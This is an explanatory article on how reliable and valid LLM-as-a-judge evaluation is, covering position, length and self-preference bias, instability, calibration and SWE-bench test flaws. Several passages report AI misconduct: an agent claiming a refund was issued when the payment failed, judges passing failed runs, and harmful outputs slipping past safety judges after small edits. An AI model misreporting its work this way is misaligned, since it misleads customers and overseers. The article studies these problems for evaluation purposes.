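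Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the highest repeat agreement in the audit (0.992), is similar, with a flip rate of 0.189 on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat agreement of 0.988 and a flip rate of 0.122. (Repeat agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two runs.) *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that reliability analysis does not detect systematic biases such as this one. It measures variation between runs, and a constant bias produces none.

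Qwen's 19-point gap from an even split of wins (0.192) comes from a separate measure, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the judge favoured the first answer or the second. The published values may also be about twice as large as the definition implies. In the example of 100 pairs, the first answer wins 119 of 200 verdicts, or 59.5 per cent, which is only 9.5 points above one half. A flip rate of 0.189 can't produce a 19-point gap under this definition.

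A low value on this measure can also be misleading. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18 per cent of pairs when the order changed. Its flips apparently went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Some may have been random, because its test-retest reliability was relatively low, at 0.888. Flips that cancel out do limited harm when someone is comparing whole models over thousands of pairs, but they matter more when someone relies on individual verdicts.

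Flips are more common on hard questions. The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.127 to 0.380. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead fell to about 0.02 on JudgeBench. These were also the two most accurate judges on that benchmark, so a plausible explanation is that position decides the verdict mainly when the judge can't identify the right answer.

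The usual fix for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments, and pairs whose verdict flips become ties, so the method doesn't recover the right verdict for them.

Judges that score one response at a time avoid order bias, but they can still give almost the same scores every time while agreeing poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3 per cent. Their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen), and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average.

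Stronger judges would probably do better. The responses also came from a very weak model, an instruction-tuned GPT-2, so many may have been similarly bad and hard to tell apart. But Tiwari's human raters did tell them apart, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is remarkably high for scores on a 100-point scale.

### Length bias

In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred answers with padded lists, but Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their newer judges. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011.

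This is good evidence that the judges weren't simply picking the longer answer, but it doesn't test how padding affects their choices. The correlation combines the effects of length and quality. A fair judge will show a positive correlation if the better answers in a set tend to be longer, and a judge with a real length bias could show a correlation of zero if the better answers tend to be shorter.

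A more direct test of length bias is to pad an answer without adding content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* did this with one fixed, harmless string on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax M2 series. So length bias is smaller in better judges, but 0.13 is still large enough to matter if a developer is choosing between a short reply and a long one. The two studies used different questions and different methods, so they don't contradict each other.

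### Repeating exactly the same request

Most providers let developers set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token, the same request often gets different replies. *The Stability Trap* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent across identical runs with settings chosen to remove randomness.

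Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to study how well a judge could tell from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. Before starting, they fixed the pass marks that the judge had to meet for stability on repetition. The judge failed twice, each time with a different scoring method, and they never ran the planned study.

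In one test, the judge read four partial solutions to each problem and gave a probability that each would end in the right answer. When the test was repeated on a tenth of the problems, the probabilities were very stable, with a median change of less than 0.01. But the rankings of the four solutions were not stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.40 between the two runs, below the pass mark of 0.90.

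The two results are consistent because most of the solutions were nearly tied. For about 84 per cent of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. In a typical group, the closest two scores differed by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a change in the third decimal place was more than enough to reorder them. In a simulation, the rankings never passed, even with as many as 500 samples per score.

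This instability isn't always harmful. If the shop's bot writes four equally good replies and the judge picks a different winner each time, the customer still gets a good reply. The instability is harmful if someone takes the ranking as evidence of quality, for example by telling a developer that the second reply was better than the third.

The other test used a judge that ranked ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them the next day. The full ranking was identical in 78 cases, below the pass mark of 99. A single swap between neighbours is enough to make two rankings differ. The same data would have looked much better by other measures, since the top choice matched in 95 cases and 98.6 per cent of the pairs were in the same order. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing a measure that fits the intended use before looking at the data. For example, a developer who uses only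 the top choice doesn't need identical rankings.

This also explains how Norman and colleagues could find reliabilities above 0.9. Their judges made one choice between two answers, so a small disturbance was much less likely to change the result.

The extra day made no difference. In follow-up tests, the median share of identical rankings was 80.5 per cent within a day and 80.0 per cent between days. The share ranged from 74 to 88 per cent across models from four providers, DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Alibaba (Qwen). None of the information that the providers returned with each reply predicted when the ranking would change.

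The likely cause is that providers' servers process requests from many customers together. The size of the batch can slightly alter the rounding in the calculations, which sometimes changes which token the model picks. Zhu and Zhang tested this on their own server with software designed to prevent the effect. Rankings matched 98.7 per cent of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3 per cent when it was handling eight other streams of requests. So a busy server can cause instability of this size, though the test doesn't prove that it did so at the four providers.

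Combining several runs can make a ranking more stable if each run varies randomly around the same underlying order. Zhu and Zhang simulated this by averaging each item's position across repeated rankings. Two separate averages of three runs gave the same order 94 per cent of the time, and two separate averages of five runs did so 98 per cent.

Zhu and Zhang also found a bias that repetition would not remove. An early version of the judge answered "A" for a correct solution and "B" for an incorrect one. When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. They therefore asked each question both ways and averaged the results, much as others do for position bias.

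Zhu and Zhang point out that all of these results come from a single type of arithmetic task, which made ranking unusually difficult. A judge should be steadier when the replies clearly differ. Their strongest advice is to measure a judge's repeat agreement in a small pilot before setting any pass mark. This is cheap, since their 100 next-day requests cost about 0.30 yuan, or a few US cents.

### Small changes to the prompt

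The shop's staff will also sometimes edit the judging prompt. If fixing a typo changes the scores, the scores partly reflect the typo. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separate this instability from disagreement with humans.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Examiners use the whole pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Choi and colleagues treat each response as a pupil and each version of the judging prompt as a question. In their model, the probability that prompt version p gives response j a score of at least k is

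P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))).

Here θⱼ is the underlying quality of the response, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and αₚ is how sharply that chance rises with quality.

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1, α is 2, and the threshold for scoring at least 4 out of 5 is 0.5. The reply then has a 73 per cent chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1.5, the chance drops to 27 per cent. The reply is the same in both cases, so we can use the model to attribute the drop to the prompt.

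Choi and colleagues gave seven judges the original prompt and three variants: one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then calculated two measures of stability. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates, and a judge needs at least 0.70 to pass. Prompt consistency is how much the spread in quality among responses with the same rating changes between versions of the prompt, as a fraction of the mean spread. A judge passes if this is no more than 0.10.

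No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o passed both on 6 of 14 criteria for text, such as the fluency of a summary, and Qwen3-30B passed both on none. A judge can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the complexity of responses, its marginal reliability was good, at 0.87, but its prompt consistency figure was 1.08, more than ten times the limit. All seven judges failed the prompt consistency test on every image task.

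The prompt test uses only four versions of each prompt, so one unlucky variant can decide the result. Choi and colleagues also relied on temperature 0 to make the scores deterministic. Given Zhu and Zhang's findings, some of the variation that Choi and colleagues attributed to the prompt might have appeared without any edit.

The model estimates the "quality" in the formula from the judge's own ratings, so the term covers whatever the judge rewards under every version of the prompt. A judge that rewarded length under all four versions could get an excellent marginal reliability.

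This is why Choi and colleagues compare the judges with human raters in a separate step. They found that judges usually spread responses over a wider range of quality than humans did. For text, judges tended to give higher quality estimates to responses that humans rated higher. For some image tasks, the judges' estimates levelled off or even fell as the human ratings rose. In their conference slides, they report correlations with human ratings of 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to 0 for images. They call the text problem a "calibration mismatch", meaning that judges and humans use the scale differently, and recommend rescaling the scores. For images, they conclude that the judges may be assessing something else entirely, which rescaling can't fix.

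The conclusion about images is convincing, but the one about text seems too favorable. Stretching or shifting a scale leaves the responses in the same order, so it can't correct a judge that ranks them differently than humans do. Even a correlation of 0.5 means the judge's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in human scores.

Better prompts made the judges' scores more stable. On a set of dialogues, a more detailed rubric cut GPT-4o's average prompt consistency figure from 0.23 to 0.12 (lower is more stable). Adding an instruction to reason step by step improved stability further for some judges, but GPT-4o-mini's figure rose from 0.16 with the original prompt to 0.33. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability, for example from 0.85 to 0.93 when Gemini 2.5 Flash rated naturalness. These experiments measured only stability, so they don't show that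 the judges' scores moved closer to human ones.

### Replacing the judge

The shop will eventually have to switch to a new judge, if only because providers retire old models. Suppose the old judge accepts 850 of 900 good replies and 50 of 100 bad ones, or 900 in total. A new judge accepts 855 of the good replies and 10 of the bad ones, which is better on both counts but comes to only 865. The shop's reported quality falls from 90 per cent to 86.5 per cent, although the bot hasn't changed.

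A newer or larger judge isn't reliably better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human judgments. Only two of the 18 single-step upgrades it tested gave a clear improvement, both from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one. That step raised accuracy on LLMBar from 0.463 to 0.617. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 scored 0.779 and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, 0.769. No two consecutive MiniMax releases differed by more than 0.022 on the sets of paired answers.

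The best judge also depended on the dataset. GLM-5.1 came first on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. Better judges tended to have less position bias. The flip rate on LLMBar was 0.320 for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 0.117 and 0.147 for the MiniMax releases.

Some evidence suggests that strong judges can be fairly interchangeable for ranking. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of methods for describing a model's internal activity in words, compared scores from GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The pairwise rank correlations were between 0.873 and 0.881. But rank correlation is unaffected by an overall shift in scores, so it would not show the drop in the shop's example. The judges could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

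Shared mistakes also explain why a panel of judges is often less accurate than expected. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time. *When the Judge Changes* took several votes from the same model and found that their errors were highly correlated. For Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the correlation was above 0.94, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

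The software around the judge can also change the score. In one of the same study's experiments, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But when the software couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, it counted it as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may have come from replacing unreadable verdicts with readable ones. A team that changes its judge can avoid most of this confusion by having the old and new judges score the same past replies and counting the verdicts its software can't read.

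## Whether the score responds to the property it names

A judge can give consistent verdicts and agree fairly well with human raters without responding to the property its score names. The shop can check for this by editing replies. Suppose the score is called "accuracy" and the bot writes that customers can return items within 30 days. The verdict should stay the same if staff reword this as "returns are open for 30 days", which states the same fact, but it should change if they replace 30 with 60.

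### A test in two parts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this idea into two measurements. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) its verdict after an edit T. Then

S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)), over edits that leave the property alone, and

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)), over edits that change the property.

S is the judge's invariance and R is its construct sensitivity. A good judge has values close to 1 for both.

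A judge that accepts every reply never changes its verdict, so its S is a perfect 1 and its R is 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless and both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately. They also prove that neither number limits the other, so a judge that ignores irrelevant changes could still have any level of construct sensitivity. Most of the usual checks on judges, such as swapping the order of two answers or padding a list, measure only invariance to irrelevant changes.

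The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes the property being scored. Changing 30 to 60 alters one character but can make a correct answer wrong, while a complete rewrite in a friendlier tone can leave accuracy unchanged. That rewrite would matter if the score were meant to measure friendliness. Someone therefore has to decide which edits should affect the score. Chen and colleagues had people decide, because a model might miss the same things as the judge.

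### How judges handled overstated claims

Chen and colleagues tested one property, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model edited the claims, and a model from a different family checked that the edits did not change the facts. Three human annotators then read each original sentence alongside its edited version, without knowing which was which, and judged whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. The study kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, because most annotators agreed that they did. It kept 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless.

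Some overstatements widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all river basins, and others strengthened it, for example from "may improve" to "substantially improves". Seven judges from a third group of model families scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues turned the scores into verdicts using cut-offs at which each judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

On average, the judges' invariance was 0.945 and their construct sensitivity was 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the overstatements. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. Average sensitivity was 0.383 for widened claims and 0.262 for strengthened ones. All seven judges were more sensitive to widened claims, though one of them by only 0.003.

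| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Wider | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Wider | 44.5% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | Wider | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Wider | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Stronger | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Stronger | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Stronger | 21.0% |
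| Clauses reordered | None | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | None | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | None | 2.9% |

Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted that judges would miss deletions, because a deleted hedge leaves nothing in the sentence to notice. The results only partly fit this explanation. Judges did worst on removed hedges but caught removed conditions more often than widened populations. Removing a condition also changed sentence length more than any other edit, which may have made it easier to detect.

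The invariance figure is high partly because the study chose cut-offs that kept it above 0.90. The main finding is how little construct sensitivity the judges had at that level. They weren't just changing verdicts at random, because R would then have been about 0.055, the same as their rate of change on harmless edits. The harmless edits also don't test for length bias, the best-known surface bias, because the study dropped two kinds of lengthening edit after annotators couldn't agree on whether they changed the claim.

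This evidence comes from one preprint about one property. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. The paper says it covers four domains but doesn't name them. Its abstract also reports a result about prompting models to be accurate, but the body says nobody has measured this yet. The main experiment doesn't depend on that result, but it would be premature to quote 0.319 as a general figure for LLM judges. A shop that cares about the difference between "refunds usually take five days" and "refunds always take five days" should test its own judge on that edit.

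### Surface cues in human and benchmark labels

Chen and colleagues suggest that judges can miss so much and still agree well with benchmark labels because the labels are partly predictable from the surface of the text. They trained simple programs to guess which of two answers the labels favoured, using only features such as length, punctuation, counts of hedging words and short strings of characters. The programs had no access to the evidence for a claim.

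The programs were right on 54.7 per cent of pairs from RM-Bench, 62.4 per cent from both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4 per cent from MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The abstract gives the range as 55 to 67 per cent for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses one at a time and has no comparable figure. On RewardBench, just picking the shorter answer was right 59.7 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is a side effect of the benchmark designers' attempt to stop longer answers from winning.

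These results change the baseline for judging agreement. The best judge in the audit by Norman and colleagues agreed with MT-Bench's human labels 84.9 per cent of the time with ties left out. That is about 35 points above chance, and a program that can't follow an answer's argument gets about half of those points. Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's "validation power", which is the agreement between humans minus the agreement that the best surface-only program can reach, with both corrected for chance. Without that correction, the difference on MT-Bench is only about 14 points, since two humans agreed 81 per cent of the time in 2023.

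If the difference were zero, a high agreement rate couldn't show whether a judge had understood the answers. Chen and colleagues give a near-extreme example from a dataset of their own. The labels depended on how each answer had been generated, and a program that used only surface features matched 99.6 per cent of the labels.

The public labels may still be right, and LLM judges may not rely on the same cues. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, and the short strings of characters carry some of the content. Unlike a prompted judge, the programs could also learn each set's quirks from its labels. When Chen and colleagues trained a program on one set and tested it on another, its kappa was only 0.157 and 0.109 in the two tests that the label formats allowed. A reward model trained on this kind of data has more opportunity than a prompted judge to pick up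 the quirks.

So agreement with such labels is weaker evidence of validity than the raw percentage suggests. A team that reports 85 per cent agreement should also report the agreement achieved by a program that uses only surface features.

### Tests that cover only part of the property

Unit tests run the code, so they might seem safe from these problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model receives the code and a description of the problem, then changes the code to fix it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the change has to pass tests that failed because of the bug, without breaking a selection of tests that passed before. People often take a score of 60 per cent to mean that the model can solve 60 per cent of real software problems.

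METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgement of the projects' maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They didn't know which patches came from AI.

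The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate, for example, scores 50 per cent. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

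Many rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards, which the tests were not meant to measure. But the maintainers also rejected some patches for breaking other code or not solving the problem. These rejections are more damaging to the benchmark because the tests are meant to detect such failures.

The study leaves open whether the models could have written acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches more likely to pass.

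Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that flawed tests and contamination now limited the value of SWE-bench Verified (described in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Contamination means that models had seen some of the problems during training, so a pass may reflect memory as much as skill. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. Epoch AI had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low in an earlier explainer, but in September 2026 it rated the benchmark "Flawed".

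METR found that tests rejected valid patches much less often. It had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. The two results are compatible. OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that models kept failing, where bad tests should be most common. METR's sample is so small that the true rate could be nearly a fifth. METR also counted a rejection as wrong only if a maintainer would have accepted the patch, which is a stricter standard than whether the patch works correctly.

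Tests that accept unmergeable patches make models look more useful than they are. Tests that reject correct solutions limit the score a model can reach by solving the tasks correctly, so a model that scores above that limit may have guessed or remembered what the faulty tests require.

### Judges that mark the wrong thing

Chatbots increasingly act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Suppose a shop's bot writes "I have issued your refund" after the payment system returns an error. A judge that reads the conversation may give the bot credit for a polite and complete reply, even though the customer has not received the refund.

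*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge passes failed runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark checks whether the final state of a database is correct, so its result doesn't depend on what the agent says. With a generic rubric, the judge had a false-pass rate of 0.173. The rate fell to 0.115 after software repeatedly rewrote the rubric, keeping the versions whose verdicts best matched the true outcomes.

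The paper describes this as "roughly half as often", but the reduction is one third. The whole difference comes from three runs and could easily be chance. The experiment used a single small model with 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to stronger judges. Writing rubrics with reference to known outcomes still makes sense, but for refunds, checking the shop's payment record is even better.

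A factuality judge can also penalize an honest report. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a system in which several AI agents work together. The original study was meant to count false statements that an agent asserted, but its judge counted any statement incompatible with the truth, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. By the same rule, if a customer service bot says "an old page on our site says 60 days, but the limit is 30", the judge would mark the mention of 60 days as a hallucination.

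A better judge doesn't solve this. Labels from three capable judges gave the same misleading result when scored in the original way. The error was also more common in one of the conditions being compared, so it biased the comparison rather than averaging out. If the shop trains a new version of its bot to point out outdated information, a judge like this could rate the new version as hallucinating more.

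A commercial score may not measure the property it names, either. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what teachers meant in interviews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations with Amazon's ready-made metrics, and trained raters scored 60 of them. When scores were averaged by model, the Coherence metric matched the human ratings best. Faithfulness and Correctness often disagreed with the raters on individual excerpts, especially when the meaning wasn't literal.

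Amazon defines faithfulness as staying grounded in the given context, with no unsupported information. A good interpretation has to go beyond what the speaker said outright, so a judge could mark it down. The metric may work well for answering questions about the shop's returns policy and badly for interpreting interviews. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores to screen out weak models but not to replace human raters. Even this recommendation is tentative, since their human sample included only 12 responses per model.

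### Judges' preference for their own outputs

A judge may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. This is a failure of invariance, because the accuracy of a reply doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The bias can occur even when the prompt doesn't name the author, since the judge may respond to familiar wording or layout.

A model may often pick its own answers because they are better, so that alone doesn't show self-preference. Suppose human raters prefer bot A's reply in 60 of 100 pairs, and judge models from other developers prefer it in about 60 too. If a judge built on bot A's model prefers bot A's reply in 70, the extra ten are evidence of self-preference.

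Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies that found this bias, both towards a judge's own answers and towards those of models from the same family. They also describe "preference leakage", which occurs when the model that generated a bot's training data is related to the judge. If the shop trains its bot on replies written by one company's model and then uses a judge from the same company, the judge may give the bot higher scores for sounding like a related model. The effect appears on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks scored by LLM judges, and is stronger when the judge and the model that generated the training data are more similar.

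Most of this evidence comes from older judges, and *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the question is still open for newer ones. It tested nine models on 1,000 language-teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 85.5 per cent, compared with 84.1 for GPT-5.4 and 83.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

As a precaution, Edgell and colleagues had the judge mark one criterion at a time as pass or fail, with an expert's answer for reference, instead of comparing two whole answers. This leaves less room for a preference about style to affect the verdict. They also found that judges from different families agreed with each other about as well as one judge agreed with itself on repeated runs. That is reassuring about individual verdicts, but a slight bias could still produce a lead of 1.4 points. They acknowledge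 that the gap at the top may be within the judge's error and leave a full audit of self-preference for future work.

The rest of the ranking doesn't settle whether the judge favored Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 came seventh, behind DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but it might have come eighth with a neutral judge. Rescoring the same responses with judges from other families would test this directly by showing whether the order changes. The same problem affects the results of Quinn and colleagues, who used one model as both the agent and the judge. Some of its false passes may have come from a bias toward its own style.

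### Whether adoption outran validation

Chehbouni and colleagues think researchers should have examined problems like these before LLM judges became standard. In a position paper published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, they challenge four assumptions behind the use of judges.

The first assumption is that an automated judge can stand in for human raters. The evidence is that judge scores correlate with human scores, but the human ratings are vague and the two sets of scores often come from different tasks. For example, the raters for SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries, compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Some rewrote the definition of fluency, and one gave no definition. A correlation between such different tasks doesn't show which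 shared property produced it.

The second assumption is that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. In one study of judges that screen chatbots for harmful content, small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to pass up to 100 per cent of them as harmless.

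The third assumption is that judges make evaluation scalable. Developers now use judges to create training data, train models and then test them. If the same biases are present at each stage, a model can score well on the final test without being better at the task. The fourth assumption is that judges are cost-effective. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are usually cheaper than people, but they note that researchers also welcomed Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for its low cost, and the quality of its data later declined.

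The argument about cost is the weakest of the four as a criticism of validity, because a cheap score can have harmful side effects and still be accurate. The argument about human raters is the strongest, because it challenges the main evidence for using judges. But it shows only that this evidence is inadequate, since a judge validated against vague ratings may still be good.

L2-Bench offers a reply to this argument, although Edgell and colleagues didn't write it as one. They replaced vague ratings with explicit pass-or-fail criteria, and 221 people with experience of language education rated the tasks and criteria, giving the criteria an average of 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy. On 326 criteria, the judge's kappa with the human majority was 0.746. Edgell and colleagues call this "strong validity evidence", on the grounds that the judge detects the same teaching quality as trained practitioners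 do.

The raters agreed much less with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.362. This overstates their disagreement, since their raw agreement was 89.8 per cent. Together, the two figures imply that about nine in ten verdicts were the same, presumably passes, which left little room for agreement above chance. The comparison also does not show that the judge is more reliable than a person. Edgell and colleagues point out that a majority vote is easier to agree with because it removes much of the individual raters' noise. A fairer comparison would measure how well each rater agrees with the majority of the others.

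The reply answers the complaint about undefined criteria, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts depend on the stated criteria. Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so a judge that responded to general polish could agree with the experts on most criteria without checking each one. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which offers guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, treats a judge's scores as valid only if they can be interpreted in terms of a concept that the user has defined. Explicit criteria define the concept, but users still need evidence that the scores reflect it.

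A judge may do better when the prompt names exactly what to look for. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 56 per cent of the overstated claims in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. In Zhu's study, the same model had a list of required points to check and caught about 90 per cent of the missing ones. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

L2-Bench could test this directly. For example, its developers could take a lesson plan that passes the criterion of suiting beginners and replace only its vocabulary with advanced words. The plan should then fail that criterion, and the verdicts on unrelated criteria should stay the same.

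## Whether a score of 0.9 means right nine times in ten

A score can track the right property and still be too high or too low. If the shop's staff see 0.9 next to a reply, they will probably assume it has a nine-in-ten chance of being correct. They may then stop checking such replies, which is safe only if the score is calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

Let S be the score of a response, and let Y be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. A scorer is calibrated if

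P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s that it gives. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that this depends on the responses as well as the scorer. A judge could be calibrated on replies about returns and badly off on replies about billing.

Few responses have exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

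ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of responses in bin m, n is the total, accₘ is the share of the bin that is correct and confₘ is its mean score. Suppose a judge scores 100 of the shop's replies, of which 70 are correct.

| Mean score | Replies | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

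The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.06. A program that gives every reply 0.7 has a lower ECE, 0, but its scores can't help anyone find the 30 wrong replies.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the scores and the outcomes:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A correct reply with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower Brier scores are better, so the judge, at 0.198, now does slightly better than the program, at 0.210. Changing the judge's three scores to the true shares of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45 would lower its Brier score only to about 0.193. Most of that remaining score comes from the judge's limited ability to tell right replies from wrong ones, which recalibration can't fix.

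*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings. After calibration, the judges' estimates of the overall share of acceptable results were within 0.1 percentage points of the true share. A constant fitted to the same labels, without any judge, did about as well.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and in small samples it can be high by chance. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) estimates that chance alone would produce an ECE of 0.20 for one group of 25 items. If the shop tests 25 replies and gets an ECE of 0.15, it has learned very little about the scorer's calibration.

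### How confident judges are when they are wrong

Landesberg also checked a judge's probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. For each pair, the judge gave a probability that answer A was better, and Landesberg compared these probabilities with how often A was better according to the reference labels. One set of probabilities came from the tokens "A" and "B", and the other came from a prompt that asked for the probability as a number.

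| Range | Token probability (mean) | A won | Elicited probability (mean) | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

When the token probability averaged 0.98, A won only 61 per cent of the time. The mean gap was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for elicited ones. These means count every bin equally, but most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom bins, where the gaps were large, so an ordinary ECE for token probabilities would probably be higher than 0.27.

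Landesberg's explanation is that a judge that must answer with one letter becomes very confident in it, whether or not it is right, while asking for a probability makes the judge consider the uncertainty. The elicited probabilities are still unreliable in the middle of the range, since A won less than half the time when the judge gave A a 0.69 chance of winning. The judge was also overconfident when it scored single answers, as its 95 per cent intervals contained the reference score only 74 per cent of the time.

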